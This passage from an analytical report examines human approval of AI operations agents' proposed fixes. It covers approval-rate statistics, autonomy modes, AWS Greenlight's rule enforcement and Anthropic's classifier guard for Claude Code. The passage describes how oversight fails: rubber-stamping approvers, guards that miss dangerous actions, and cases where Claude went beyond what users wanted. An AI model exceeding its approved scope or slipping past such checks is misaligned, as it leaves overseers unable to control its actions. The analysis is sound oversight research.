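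Switching an Azure SRE Agent response plan to Autonomous also permits more than the actions the team has approved, because the autonomy level applies to the whole plan. For example, if a plan handles every high-memory alert on a website, a team might switch it to Autonomous after approving 12 restarts in a row. The agent can then also add capacity or roll back a release, even if it never proposed either during the trial. Datadog's guardrails let a team limit permission more closely to what it has tested, by allowing one type of action on one service. An Azure customer can get a similar result by leaving the plan in Review mode and adding a global allow rule for that one restart command.

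### What an approval rate can show

Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, and d the chance that an approver denies a wrong one. If approvers never deny a correct proposal, they deny a share pd of all proposals, so the approval rate is 1 − pd.

Very different teams can have the same approval rate. The table shows three of them, with 1,000 proposals each.

| | Careful approvers | Hurried approvers | Approvers who barely look |
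|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are wrong (p) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of denying a wrong one (d) | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Denials | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong actions carried out | 0 | 40 | 190 |
| Share of approved actions that are wrong | 0% | About 4% | About 19% |

All three teams could say they consistently approve the agent's proposals. A 99% approval rate is possible with any error rate from 1% upward, so it doesn't show whether the agent is good or the approvers are careless.

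The approval rate does show how many mistakes the approval step prevents. Each of these teams would carry out ten more wrong actions per 1,000 if it removed approval. This is the best argument for the vendors' advice, because a team that never denies anything blocks no mistakes and loses time waiting for approvals. But removing approval wouldn't help the hurried team with the 40 mistakes it already lets through. That team needs more careful reviews, or an agent that can only recommend fixes.

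Real approvers also deny correct proposals, for example when a restart should wait until after the lunchtime rush. If f is the chance of denying a correct proposal, the approval rate becomes 1 − pd − (1 − p)f. With the careful team's agent and f at 4%, the rate falls to about 95%, although the agent is no worse. A team that denies more proposals may be more cautious about timing.

A team could estimate d, the share of wrong proposals that approvers deny, by mixing in test proposals that it knows are wrong and blocking them from running. If approvers denied four out of 20, d would be about 20%. If they also denied 1% of real proposals, about 5% of real proposals would be wrong, assuming that approvers never deny right ones. This estimate is rough because four out of 20 is consistent with a d from about 6% to 44%, which would put the agent's error rate between about 2% and 17%.

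### How many approvals are enough?

A team may see very few proposals of any one kind in two to four weeks. If the true denial rate is q, the chance of n approvals in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the denial rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The table gives the bound for a team that sees three proposals of one kind a week and denies none.

| Approvals in a row | Time at three a week | 95% upper bound on the denial rate |
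|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 weeks | 39% |
| 12 | 4 weeks | 22% |
| 60 | 20 weeks | 5% |
| 299 | Almost 2 years | 1% |

This team could follow Microsoft's advice exactly and still not be able to rule out a long-run denial rate of one proposal in five. It would need 15 proposals a week to reach 60 in four weeks. A minimum number of proposals would therefore be a better rule than a minimum number of weeks.

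These bounds apply to how often approvers deny a proposal, and the agent could be wrong much more often. If approvers catch only a fifth of wrong proposals, 60 approvals in a row are consistent with an agent that is wrong about 24% of the time.

The formula also assumes that each proposal has the same chance of denial, regardless of what happened to the others. Outages often break this assumption. If one bad release sets off eight identical alerts in a night and the approver accepts the same restart eight times, the team learns little more than it would from one approval. The chance of denial may also fall over time as approvers get used to accepting proposals. And if the vendor changes the underlying language model, the earlier approvals become weaker evidence about what the agent will propose next.

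Picking out the patterns with perfect records also favors those that were lucky. Suppose a team watches 20 kinds of fix, each with a true denial rate of 10%, and sees 12 proposals of each kind. By chance alone, five or six of the 20 will probably have no denials. The team would switch those to Autonomous, though they are no safer than the rest. It can avoid this by using the first few weeks to choose candidates and then testing them on new proposals.

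### Evidence from outcomes

A team can learn more by recording whether each fix cleared the symptom, whether anyone had to undo it, and whether the same alert returned within a week or so. These records may reveal a wrong proposal that the approver missed, which the approval rate would not.

In Datadog's example, a team repeatedly approves higher memory limits for workloads in CrashLoopBackOff, the Kubernetes label for a program that keeps crashing after restarts. If the team approved 12 increases for 12 different services and none crashed again, the fix appears to work. If it approved all 12 for the same service, the fix isn't lasting, and the service may have a memory leak. In both cases, the team has approved the same class of fix several times, the pattern that leads Bits to recommend automation.

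Outcomes can also be misleading, because some faults go away on their own, which can make a useless restart look successful. An engineer should work out the real cause afterward for at least a sample of incidents.

Outcome records don't solve the problem of small samples. If all 12 of an agent's fixes succeed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 22%. Results combined from many customers would help a small team more than another month of watching its own agent. A vendor could publish these for each type of fix, showing how often people later reversed it or the fault returned.

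Once a fix becomes autonomous, approvers no longer have the chance to deny it, so the team may not notice if the agent gets worse. The team could keep sending a random one in ten of these fixes to an approver. Bits files reports after its autonomous fixes, but they help only if somebody reads them.

### The case for fewer approvals

Approvals can prolong outages. If each one takes six minutes, as in Microsoft's database demonstration, 100 approvals add ten hours of disruption. Stopping one wrong action among those 100 justifies the approvals only if that action would have done more harm than the ten hours of disruption. A needless restart causes about a minute of downtime, so a team might reasonably let the agent restart applications without asking. A mistaken switch to a standby database could lose orders permanently, which may well justify requiring approval.

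Microsoft argues for fewer approvals in its August 2026 article, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*. If every meaningful action needs approval, a person is "still operating the system one click at a time". Approving only the overall plan doesn't work either, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one incident and change its plan between any two of them. Microsoft still wants people to review irreversible actions with serious consequences.

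For everything else, Microsoft proposes a guard, separate from the agent's own reasoning, that assesses the risk of each action before it runs, based on the operation, the target and the evidence together. The guard lets low-risk actions with current evidence proceed and sends the others to a person. Under those rules, three restarts might turn out as follows.

| Proposed action | Deciding factor | Result |
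|---|---|---|
| Restart a test server that has stopped responding | Low risk and current evidence | Runs at once |
| Restart the main production database | Critical target | Waits for a person |
| Restart the test server while monitoring is down | No current evidence | Waits for a person |

The last row shows why this could be better than switching a whole pattern to Autonomous. A team might have approved the test server's restart 60 times, always with a working monitor. Those approvals provide no evidence about what the agent should do when it can't see the server's condition, but a rule that matches only the command would still allow the restart.

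The guard could also lead to more careful reviews. If it cleared 90 of every 100 proposals, approvers would have ten times as long for each of the remaining ten, though they might not use that time to examine the evidence.

The design depends on how often the guard clears a harmful action, but Microsoft's article gives no figure for this. If the guard relies on the same faulty log as the agent, it may make the same mistake. Microsoft wants the evidence corroborated, which should help if the second source is independent. The company is still building this part of the system and calls it the "least settled" area of its design.

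The article states that every change currently requires human approval. This conflicts with the documented Autonomous mode and with the article's later description of an agent that responds to incidents by taking low-risk actions and pausing before the rest.

### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026, AWS released a preview of another way to reduce approvals, a service called Greenlight that checks AI agents' actions against fixed rules. Wheatley says many users feel that waiting for human approval defeats the purpose of automation.

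Greenlight uses automated reasoning, which means using mathematical logic to determine whether a statement follows from a set of rules and assumptions. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how a team sets it up:

1. The team chooses source material, such as runbooks, security standards and records of earlier tool calls.
2. A language model drafts rules from this material.
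3. Greenlight looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access.
4. The team sees which recorded calls a proposed change would block, and decides whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to a gateway or sandbox outside the agent, which checks every tool call and blocks any that break a rule.

The agent can't use any tool or network destination that the team hasn't allowed. Because the checks happen outside the agent, it can't change the rules or use a persuasive argument to get around them.

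The proof can reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. Greenlight considers every order in which the agent could call its tools and looks for one that breaks a rule, explains Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). In the online shop with two database copies, db-2 and db-3, a rule might let the agent restart one copy if it has already found the other healthy. The agent could check both, restart db-2 and then restart db-3 before db-2 is back. Each restart follows the rule, but product searches stop working. An engineer who tested only one check followed by one restart would miss this. Greenlight could find it in advance if the team had also specified that the agent must never restart both copies in the same task.

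A proof also depends on its assumptions. Greenlight assumes that tool reports are accurate, so if a health check wrongly reports that db-3 is working, the agent may still take both copies offline. Dickson adds that a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. A ban on restarting "db-1" might therefore miss "DB-1". Some checks end without an answer. AWS's check of what the agent can reach covers only the gateway the customer names, not others the agent might use.

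Consistent rules can still be wrong. Dickson points out that mathematics can't prove the rulebook is correct. If the runbook recommends a restart for a fault that a restart makes worse, Greenlight will enforce that rule exactly as written.

*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made the case for Greenlight by saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops. The correct figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. His calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any single error ruins the task. An AI operations agent spends many of its steps reading logs and graphs, where a mistake often only wastes time, so its chance of success should be higher.

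Greenlight also prevents only errors that break a rule, and an agent can follow every rule and still restart a healthy server. If half of Garman's errors broke a rule, and the agent recovered every time Greenlight blocked one, the chance of success over 1,000 loops would rise to about 61%. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes an AWS director promising "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement", but that describes only how reliably Greenlight applies the rules.

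With Greenlight, people approve rules in advance instead of approving each action. This should work well for precise limits, such as never restarting the main database during a backup, but less well for instructions like "restart the server if it seems stuck", because somebody has to decide what "stuck" means. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst whom CBINEWS also cites, asks what happens when the agent tries something that no rule covers. Greenlight blocks tools that the team hasn't allowed, but an allowed tool may have uses that nobody foresaw.

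A team that approves 40 drafted rules without reading them carefully could also make a mistake that affects every later incident. Greenlight can infer rules from the agent's past actions, which may include wrong ones that people approved. About 4% of the approved actions in the hurried team's records were wrong, and Greenlight might draft a rule that permits more of them. The team should remove known mistakes from those records before using them to draft rules.

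Datadog is among the companies that are adopting Greenlight or plan to, so its rules may eventually affect Datadog's customers.

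## What have customers and vendors published about approvals in practice?

No vendor of an AI operations agent appears to have published an approval rate. Customer stories include how quickly the agents find faults and how often they identify the right cause, but not how many proposed fixes people approved. A few engineers describe their own use in more detail, which gives some idea of what people read before approving or rejecting a fix.

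A useful account of approvals would report how many actions the agent proposed, what share people approved, how long they took to decide, and which evidence they opened. None of this appears in the 42 stories on AWS's customer page, the 12 testimonials in Datadog's *Bits Investigation*, or Microsoft's product announcements from its November 2026 Ignite conference.

Four longer accounts come from people who work with an agent. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the team that runs Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, published *Stories from the Factory Floor*. *PagerDuty for AI* (PagerDuty, 2026) shows PagerDuty engineers using the company's own agent. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) reports a 17-week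 study of one Amazon team.

| Account | Proposals made | Share approved | Time to decide | Evidence opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somarouthu | About 250 investigations a month | Not given | Not given | The engineer read the agent's summary |
| LaunchDarkly | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| PagerDuty | One example | Not given | Not given | The responder asked which code to change |
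| D'Antonio and Xie | Not given | "Most" suggested runbook edits | Not given | Not given |

### Faster repairs and accurate diagnoses

When AWS released its agent in March 2026, it said preview customers and partners had reported up to 75% shorter resolution times, 80% faster investigations and 94% root-cause accuracy. AWS doesn't say how many customers or incidents these figures cover, or who judged whether a root cause was correct.

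Two customers in the same announcement arrived at such numbers by comparing a single incident with their own estimate of how long it would otherwise have taken. Western Governors University resolved an incident in 28 minutes and estimated that it would otherwise have taken two hours, a 77% improvement. Zenchef, a restaurant software company, traced a fault in 20 to 30 minutes and estimated that the same work would have taken one to two hours by hand.

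AWS has also published two different causes for the Zenchef fault. The March announcement gives the cause as a permissions error on a server that hosts GitHub, while the customer page gives it as new code that couldn't handle an unexpected database value. The two accounts are otherwise nearly the same, including the company hackathon and the manager's quote, so at least one of the causes is presumably wrong.

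Some of AWS's partners, which run cloud systems for other companies, report how many investigations they tried.

| Partner | Investigations | Root-cause accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Axrail | 5 | 100% |
| Serverworks | 5 | 100% |
| Rapyder | 50 | 92% |
| CloudThat | 50 | 84% |
| Megazone Cloud | 28 | 66–72% |

Together these come to about 85%, below AWS's 94%. The partners chose different faults, so the combined figure is only a rough check. Classmethod "anticipated" 89% accuracy across 200 investigations. Another partner, Xtremax, measured over 80% on simulated incidents.

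The stories mostly don't explain how anyone established the true cause. If engineers judged a diagnosis correct by reading the agent's own explanation, they would have counted a persuasive wrong answer as a success, and the accuracy figure would depend on how carefully they reviewed the agent's work.

Datadog also advertises on its page that its agent helps teams restore services 90% faster, and an engineer at the delivery company iFood reports there a 70% cut in resolution time. Datadog doesn't say which incidents either number covers or how it was calculated.

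Vendors also choose which stories to publish, and small trials make it easy to find flattering ones. Suppose 100 companies each try an agent on five incidents, and the agent finds the right cause 80% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about 33 companies could truthfully report perfect accuracy.

Selection probably affects approvals even more. A team that rejected most of an agent's proposals would probably drop the product before anyone asked for a testimonial, so the published stories would overrepresent teams that approve often, whether because their agent works well or because they don't check its proposals. AWS did publish Megazone's 66–72%, so the page isn't limited to perfect scores.

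### Why none of this implies an approval rate

AWS published the 75% and 94% figures five months before its agent could make changes in a customer's account, so customers had no changes to approve yet.

If an agent with 94% accuracy had an approval step, its approval rate could be almost anything. Suppose it diagnoses 100 faults, gets six wrong and proposes one fix for each. If approvers accept every fix, the approval rate is 100%. If they deny only the six fixes based on wrong diagnoses, it is 94%. If they also deny 30 fixes for correctly diagnosed faults, perhaps because a restart would interrupt customers at a busy hour, it falls to 64%.

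Resolution times include the approver's decision but don't show how long it took. Amazon Ads reports that investigations across nine teams became 58% shorter and resolution times 33% shorter. If nothing else about the repairs changed, investigation must originally have taken about 57% of the total, because 58% of 57% is 33%. An incident that used to last 100 minutes would now last 67, with 24 minutes for the investigation and 43 for everything else. The approver's review could take anywhere from ten seconds to ten minutes of those 43.

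Amazon Ads also reports that 86% of tickets received an automated root-cause analysis. This is not an approval rate, because it counts tickets whether or not anyone agreed with the analysis.

Estimates of hours saved may leave out the approver's work. Hitachi Systems India used the agent to investigate a Kubernetes fault in about five minutes, estimated that an engineer would have needed 25 to 30, and projected savings of 40 to 42 hours over 100 similar incidents. That is about 25 minutes per incident, the full difference between the agent's five minutes and the upper estimate of 30, which leaves no time for anyone to read the agent's findings. A team that stopped reviewing proposals would therefore come closer to the projected savings than one that reviewed them carefully.

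### Amazon's Kiro team

Somarouthu's team runs the service that sends Kiro users' chat requests to AI models. A program monitors the team's ticket queues and starts a session of Kiro CLI, the company's command-line agent, for each new ticket.

At 2:33 a.m. one Sunday, an alarm fired because a model's responses were stalling partway through. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent posted a diagnosis on the ticket, with the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read the brief and typed one sentence.

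Somarouthu gives two versions of the sentence, "file the escalation" and "address the production bug", so it is unclear which one the engineer typed and whether it matched the recommendation. The 13 minutes and 35 seconds cover only the time up to the diagnosis, and the post doesn't include how long the engineer then took to read it and reply.

The timing of this example is typical. The team runs about 250 investigations a month, and the median investigation takes 13.6 minutes. That monthly volume is more than enough to measure an approval rate. If engineers accepted 95% of 250 recommendations, one month of data could be used to estimate the long-run rate to within about three percentage points, assuming independent decisions.

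Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads. This is a useful measure of risk, since only about 31 calls in every 1,000 could change something, but it doesn't measure what people approve. Every change an agent proposes could be bad even if nearly all its calls are harmless reads.

The team limits what the agent may do in several ways:

- **AWS accounts.** The agent has read-only access, so it can't restart a server or change a setting there.
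- **Code.** It increasingly drafts fixes and new alarm thresholds, but a person must review each one.
- **Playbooks.** After an unfamiliar incident, it drafts instructions for next time, which engineers review. The library has 107 of these.

The engineer in the example therefore decided what should happen next, but didn't approve a command for the agent to run on production. The engineer might reasonably have spent less time on this decision than on approving a restart, because a mistaken escalation would waste another team's time, while a mistaken restart could cut off customers.

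Every claim the agent posts links to the query behind it, so an engineer could easily check the brief. A week earlier, for example, an alarm had suggested that a new model was short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the part of the system that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. An approver could rerun that query to check the finding. Somarouthu doesn't report how often anyone follows the links.

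The post contains one rough indication of how often people disagree with the agent. The team has stored "hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs", which could mean anything from about one correction for every 45 runs (200 in 9,000) to nearly one for every two (900 in 2,000). An engineer might also correct a detail and still accept the conclusion, so a correction isn't necessarily a rejection.

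The system stores each of these corrections as a lesson and adds it to every later session, but the process that captured lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. Even a careful reviewer may not notice that an earlier, unchecked lesson influenced a diagnosis. Teams that let an agent learn from approvals therefore need to review its stored lessons as well as its proposals.

Somarouthu writes that on-call engineers now review a finished investigation at 2:46 instead of starting one at 2:33. This saves them tedious work, but may give them less of the practice at finding faults that they need to recognize a wrong diagnosis. Palcuie raises the same concern in a talk on incident response, asking how teams can use AI on call without eroding human expertise.

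### LaunchDarkly's pull requests

LaunchDarkly's Foundation team, which keeps the company's platform running, automates more of the repair process than the Kiro team does. It uses three agents built with Cursor, an AI coding tool, to turn an alert into a proposed code change.

1. The triage agent reads the alert, the logs and the state of the release. If it has at least medium confidence that the incident is real and that someone can act on it, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket.
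2. The validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and pass the ticket to a person.
3. The implementation agent makes the change, opens a pull request and asks the on-call engineer to review it.

No engineer has to decide anything until the pull request, unless an agent hands over the ticket earlier. Salem, the engineer who wrote the post, says that the validator "does not rubber-stamp anything", but doesn't say in the post how many plans it rejected or how many pull requests engineers merged or closed.

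LaunchDarkly could probably calculate these numbers. Its tickets have separate states for a fix that a person declined and one that is waiting for a person, so silence wouldn't count as a rejection. The team considered using "Won't Fix" for both, but that would have broken duplicate detection. It also tried using Slack reactions to pass work between agents and found them impossible to audit, a problem that a team collecting approvals through emoji would share.

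A merge rate would reflect the whole process, including the validator. Suppose the triage agent writes 100 plans, 30 of them wrong, and the validator stops 24 of the wrong ones. Engineers then see 70 good fixes and six bad ones. If they merge only the good ones, the merge rate is 92%. With the same agent and engineers but no validator, it would be 70%. A count of approvals would also have to exclude the validator's, because the tickets use "approval" for its automated decisions.

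Meta has published this kind of number for an agent that repairs failing software tests. According to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), engineers accepted and merged 25.5% of the nearly 1,600 changes the agent submitted over three months, after automated checks had already removed weak fixes. The result shows that a company can count such decisions and that people may turn down most of what an agent offers. It isn't a good estimate for production repairs, which are usually more urgent than fixing a failing test.

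### PagerDuty's scenario and its own engineers

PagerDuty has published the plainest description of a shallow review. In Russo's May 2026 post about the company's agent, an alert fires when checkout errors increase at an online shop. The agent connects the errors to a recent database migration, finds three similar incidents and recommends a workflow called "Run Database Optimization". The responder clicks the button to run it "after a quick gut check", and the problem goes away.

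Russo introduces this illustration as how the process "might look", and nobody timed a real responder. The illustration does show what PagerDuty considers acceptable in a product post. The post adds that people were consulted on every major decision.

The agent's summary shows only that the errors began around the time of the migration. If the migration removed an index the checkout relies on, someone may need to restore it, and an optimization workflow might add load to a database that is already performing poorly. A more careful responder could have compared the slow queries from before and after the migration, or looked up what fixed the three earlier incidents.

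PagerDuty's engineers describe a slower kind of review, which they use on their own chat assistant, the Insights Agent. The assistant answers questions about a customer's incidents. Another AI model scores its answers, and an incident opens when the scores fall too low. In the engineers' example, the assistant had become worse at choosing which tool to use.

The SRE Agent checked whether the scores had recovered, read the failed conversations and looked for recent code changes. It found a real but minor decline and recommended closing the incident, with some follow-up work. The responder then asked exactly what to change, and the agent suggested edits to the assistant's instructions. Engineers can test such edits by replaying the failed conversations.

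That test is better evidence than the agent's explanation, and the responder had time to use it. PagerDuty says a person usually can't fix a drop in answer quality in 15 minutes. An engineer facing a checkout failure has less time and often can't replay the fault. PagerDuty doesn't report whether the responder closed the incident or used the edits, and gives no counts for other incidents.

### Seventeen weeks at AWS

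D'Antonio and Xie come closest to reporting an approval rate. They gave an agent to a team of eight on-call engineers at Amazon, who handled 232 incident tickets during the study. The agent commented on each new ticket with a likely cause and recommended steps. In the second phase, it also compared its advice with what the engineers had done and suggested improvements to the runbooks.

The paper reports that "most suggestions were accepted" but gives no number. The suggestions were edits to documents, which the engineers could consider after the incident, and a bad edit would do no harm until somebody followed it.

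The study's weekly figures make it hard to tell what "most" means. The team submitted 28 runbook updates for 77 tickets in the first phase, before the agent began suggesting edits, and 21 for 155 tickets in the second. Updates per ticket therefore fell from 0.36 to 0.14. The agent may have found nothing to improve in many cases, or engineers may have combined several suggestions into one update. They may also have ignored some suggestions, which an acceptance rate based only on reviewed edits would miss. The study reports 28 updates in total, but its tables add up to 49.

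Reviewers caught at least one mistake. The agent had recommended adding a step to check a log file that didn't exist for that service, an idea that apparently came from another service's runbook. A reviewer familiar with the system would notice this quickly, though a plausible but unnecessary step would be harder to catch.

D'Antonio and Xie warn that people might start ignoring the reviews if there were many more of them. Their data give this some support. In the two busiest consecutive weeks of the second phase, the team handled 48 tickets and submitted only two updates. However, it also submitted none in a quieter week with 11 tickets, so workload can't be the whole explanation.

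The paper also reports faster resolution, but in its tables automatic alarm tickets stayed open an average of about 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. The agent was active in both phases, and the paper has no resolution times from before the agent was introduced, so readers can't tell from it whether the agent sped up repairs.

### What engineers say they check

Interviews with six engineers suggest that some people check an agent's advice closely. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of an agent that diagnoses Kubernetes faults, reports that on-call engineers at one industrial site verify each command before they run it. The engineers all belonged to one team and were assessing a tool developed within their own organization, which the paper acknowledges may have made them more positive about it.

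The engineers also ran the commands themselves, and might check less closely if they only had to press Approve.

The form of the evidence also affects how easily people can check it. *Log-Insight* (2026) examines an agent that lists the exact log statistics behind each of its hypotheses. In one example, a server address appears in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs from successful requests. An engineer can confirm both numbers with a database query before acting. According to the paper, engineers at first hesitated to act on the agent's summaries, and they said that being able to verify individual clues was the main thing that let them adopt the tool.

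An approver could confirm that 15.3% of the error logs contain the address and still approve the wrong fix. The other 84.7% don't contain it, so restarting that server might leave most of the errors in place.

Some customer stories suggest lighter checking. LG CNS, a Korean technology company, writes on AWS's page that "occasional human validation was still needed". The games publisher Habby says its engineers can read the agent's full findings without logging into the AWS console. This is convenient at night, but it means they can make a decision having seen only the data the agent selected. Neither company reports how often its engineers look beyond the agent's findings.

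Other claims are harder to use as evidence. A slide from USENIX's 2026 SREcon conference states, without data, that human oversight "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. The same slide attributes 97% of AI-related breaches to a lack of human oversight, which would be a reason for more oversight.

The word "approval" can also cover decisions that no person makes at the time. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports an interview with the president of NeuBird, which sells an incident-management agent. The company says it can roll out a security patch with the customer's "approvals and gates" in milliseconds to seconds. Nobody can read a proposal in milliseconds, so at that speed the approvals must be rules that the customer set in advance or checks that software performs. If NeuBird published an approval rate that included them, readers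 would learn little from it about human review.

### Measuring review depth from approval records

Some products already record part of the data customers would need to produce their own figures rather than wait for vendors to publish them. The table shows what customers can learn from these records.

| Measure | Azure SRE Agent | AWS's agent | Datadog's Action History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decided proposals that people approved | Yes | Probably | No |
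| Time between proposal and decision | Yes | Probably | No |
| Questions the approver asked first | Probably | Perhaps | No |
| Evidence the approver opened elsewhere | No | No | No |
| Share of wrong proposals that people denied | Only with further tests | Only with further tests | No |

Decision times are most useful when they are very short. An approver who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds to read a 300-word proposal. If 40 of a team's 100 approvals arrive within 20 seconds, the people who gave them can't have read the whole proposal in that time. They may have followed the investigation as it ran, so teams should measure decision time from when the agent first posts its findings.

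The share of decisions made below a fixed time is more informative than the average time, which would hide such quick approvals. If 40 approvals take ten seconds each and 60 take ten minutes each, the average is just over six minutes, which suggests careful review.

Azure SRE Agent's log may also show whether approvers asked for more evidence. Microsoft records the agent's replies and the input and output of each tool call. If an approver asks whether traffic rose before the memory alert, the log should contain a new query and a reply between the proposal and the decision. A customer could count these exchanges, but the count would miss any approver who checked a graph elsewhere instead of asking the agent.

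Comparing how long an engineer spends on each proposal during a shift could reveal fatigue. An engineer who takes 90 seconds over the first proposal and eight seconds over the tenth may have stopped reading. But if all ten proposals are for the same restart for the same reason, a quick decision might be sensible, so a customer should compare proposals of different kinds.

None of Azure SRE Agent's nine event types records a person opening a graph, expanding a log or scrolling through a proposal. A customer whose monitoring software logs who views each dashboard could match those records with the approvals. For example, if the approver opened the memory graph at 3:52 and approved the restart at 3:54, that would be good evidence of some review, but not that the approver understood the graph.

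Microsoft's sample queries show that the basic figures would be easy to produce. One counts the incidents the agent resolved and those it only helped with, much like the totals Microsoft publishes. Another lists individual approval decisions but doesn't count them. Each incident record also includes the mode, so a customer could count the incidents the agent resolved in Review mode and then look up the approvals for each.

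The small version of the agent inside the Azure Container Apps portal keeps even fewer records. The only record of a session is a transcript that the user can download afterward, so a company that wants to study those approvals would have to ask its engineers to save every transcript.

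## What do coding agents and surveys add where operations figures are missing?

Coding agents provide measured approval rates, which no vendor of operations agents appears to have published. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but only 61% of its plans. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, about one person in seven refused a dangerous command. Surveys of operations staff add less, because they mostly measure attitudes or don't define what counts as checking.

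### Permission prompts and plans

A permission prompt in Claude Code shows the developer a command or file change to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives 97%. Neither post gives the period or the number of prompts, so the increase may come from a different way of counting.

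The August post also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The same product can therefore have an approval rate of 97% or 61%, depending on what users are approving. A developer has more to disagree with in a plan than in a command that runs some tests, and changing a plan takes little effort before the work starts.

An operations agent's proposal is partly a plan because it rests on a diagnosis, so approvers might reject these proposals more often than Claude Code users reject commands. But rejecting a fix can prolong an outage, which is more serious than the delay from rejecting a plan in a coding session. An engineer may therefore accept a fix at 3 a.m. that they would have sent back during the day.

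The 97% also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. An approval rate from Azure SRE Agent's log can also leave out commands that ran without a prompt.

### Catching a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

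The 13.6% figure is an estimate of the chance that an approver denies a wrong proposal, but it fits poorly with the 97% approval rate. If users refused 13.6% of wrong commands and no correct ones, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of Claude's commands were wrong. That is hard to believe, since Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. Users probably refuse many harmless commands because they want the job done another way. They may also catch more mistakes in their own projects than the testers did in a test environment.

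An on-call engineer knows the system and has to deal with the consequences, so they have more reason than a paid tester to read a proposal. An operations agent may also ask for approval only once or twice during an incident, which makes 17% a closer comparison than 5%. But the testers could see the danger in the text of the command. The command to restart a healthy server looks the same as the command to restart a frozen one, so the engineer has to check the evidence, often with customers waiting.

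Anthropic published the test to support its decision to make auto mode the default. In this mode, a second AI model checks Claude's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the test, it stopped 89% of the planted commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the other 11% would still have gone through.

These results are relevant to the guard that Microsoft has proposed for operations agents without giving an error rate. Anthropic had earlier tested its own check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed nine of them (17%), which is consistent with a long-run miss rate of about 9% to 30%.

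Anthropic withholds the output of Claude's tools from its check so that an attacker can't influence the check through a log or a web page. The check could flag deleting a production database as dangerous, but it wouldn't have access to a graph showing that the server Claude wants to restart is healthy. A check for an operations agent would need that evidence. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

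### Automatic approval and experience

Developers give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines interactive sessions, and its figures on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

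Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may only have been adjusting the settings to match their existing preferences.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (separate stretches of work) compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, presumably from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This can work for a long coding task, but it works badly for a restart, which is over before anyone can stop it, and there may be nobody watching at night.

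The trend toward automatic approval seems more likely to carry over to operations, since Microsoft's and Datadog's advice is consistent with it. However, operations teams would have much less experience to base it on. A team that sees three proposals a week would need almost five years to see 750.

### Why merging code is a different decision

Suppose an agent finds that a web application keeps running out of memory and opens a pull request to fix the leak. A reviewer can wait a few hours, run the tests and request changes before the fix reaches the running application. If the merged fix turns out to be wrong, another pull request can usually reverse it. By contrast, a restart takes effect within seconds, and nobody can undo the interruption to customers.

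| | Permission prompt in a coding agent | Pull request | Live fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time pressure** | The agent waits, but customers usually don't | Usually low | High during an outage |
| **Cost of a mistake** | Often a change to the developer's own files | A fault that colleagues can fix or reverse | Immediate harm to customers |
| **Who approves** | The developer who gave the agent the task | That developer or a colleague | The on-call engineer or an administrator |
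| **Share of proposals that are wrong** | Unknown, but most are routine | Unknown, though reviewers turn down many | Unpublished |

The difference is smaller if a company releases merged code automatically. Some merges are also hard to reverse, such as one that deletes a column of customer data. But merged code usually remains available for inspection, and people do return to fix it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) studies these fixes. It cites earlier research that found developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that their changes to agents' code are more often corrections.

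Studies of pull requests apply most directly to operations agents that propose code, such as Datadog's and LaunchDarkly's, and are weaker evidence about restarts.

### How often people merge agents' code

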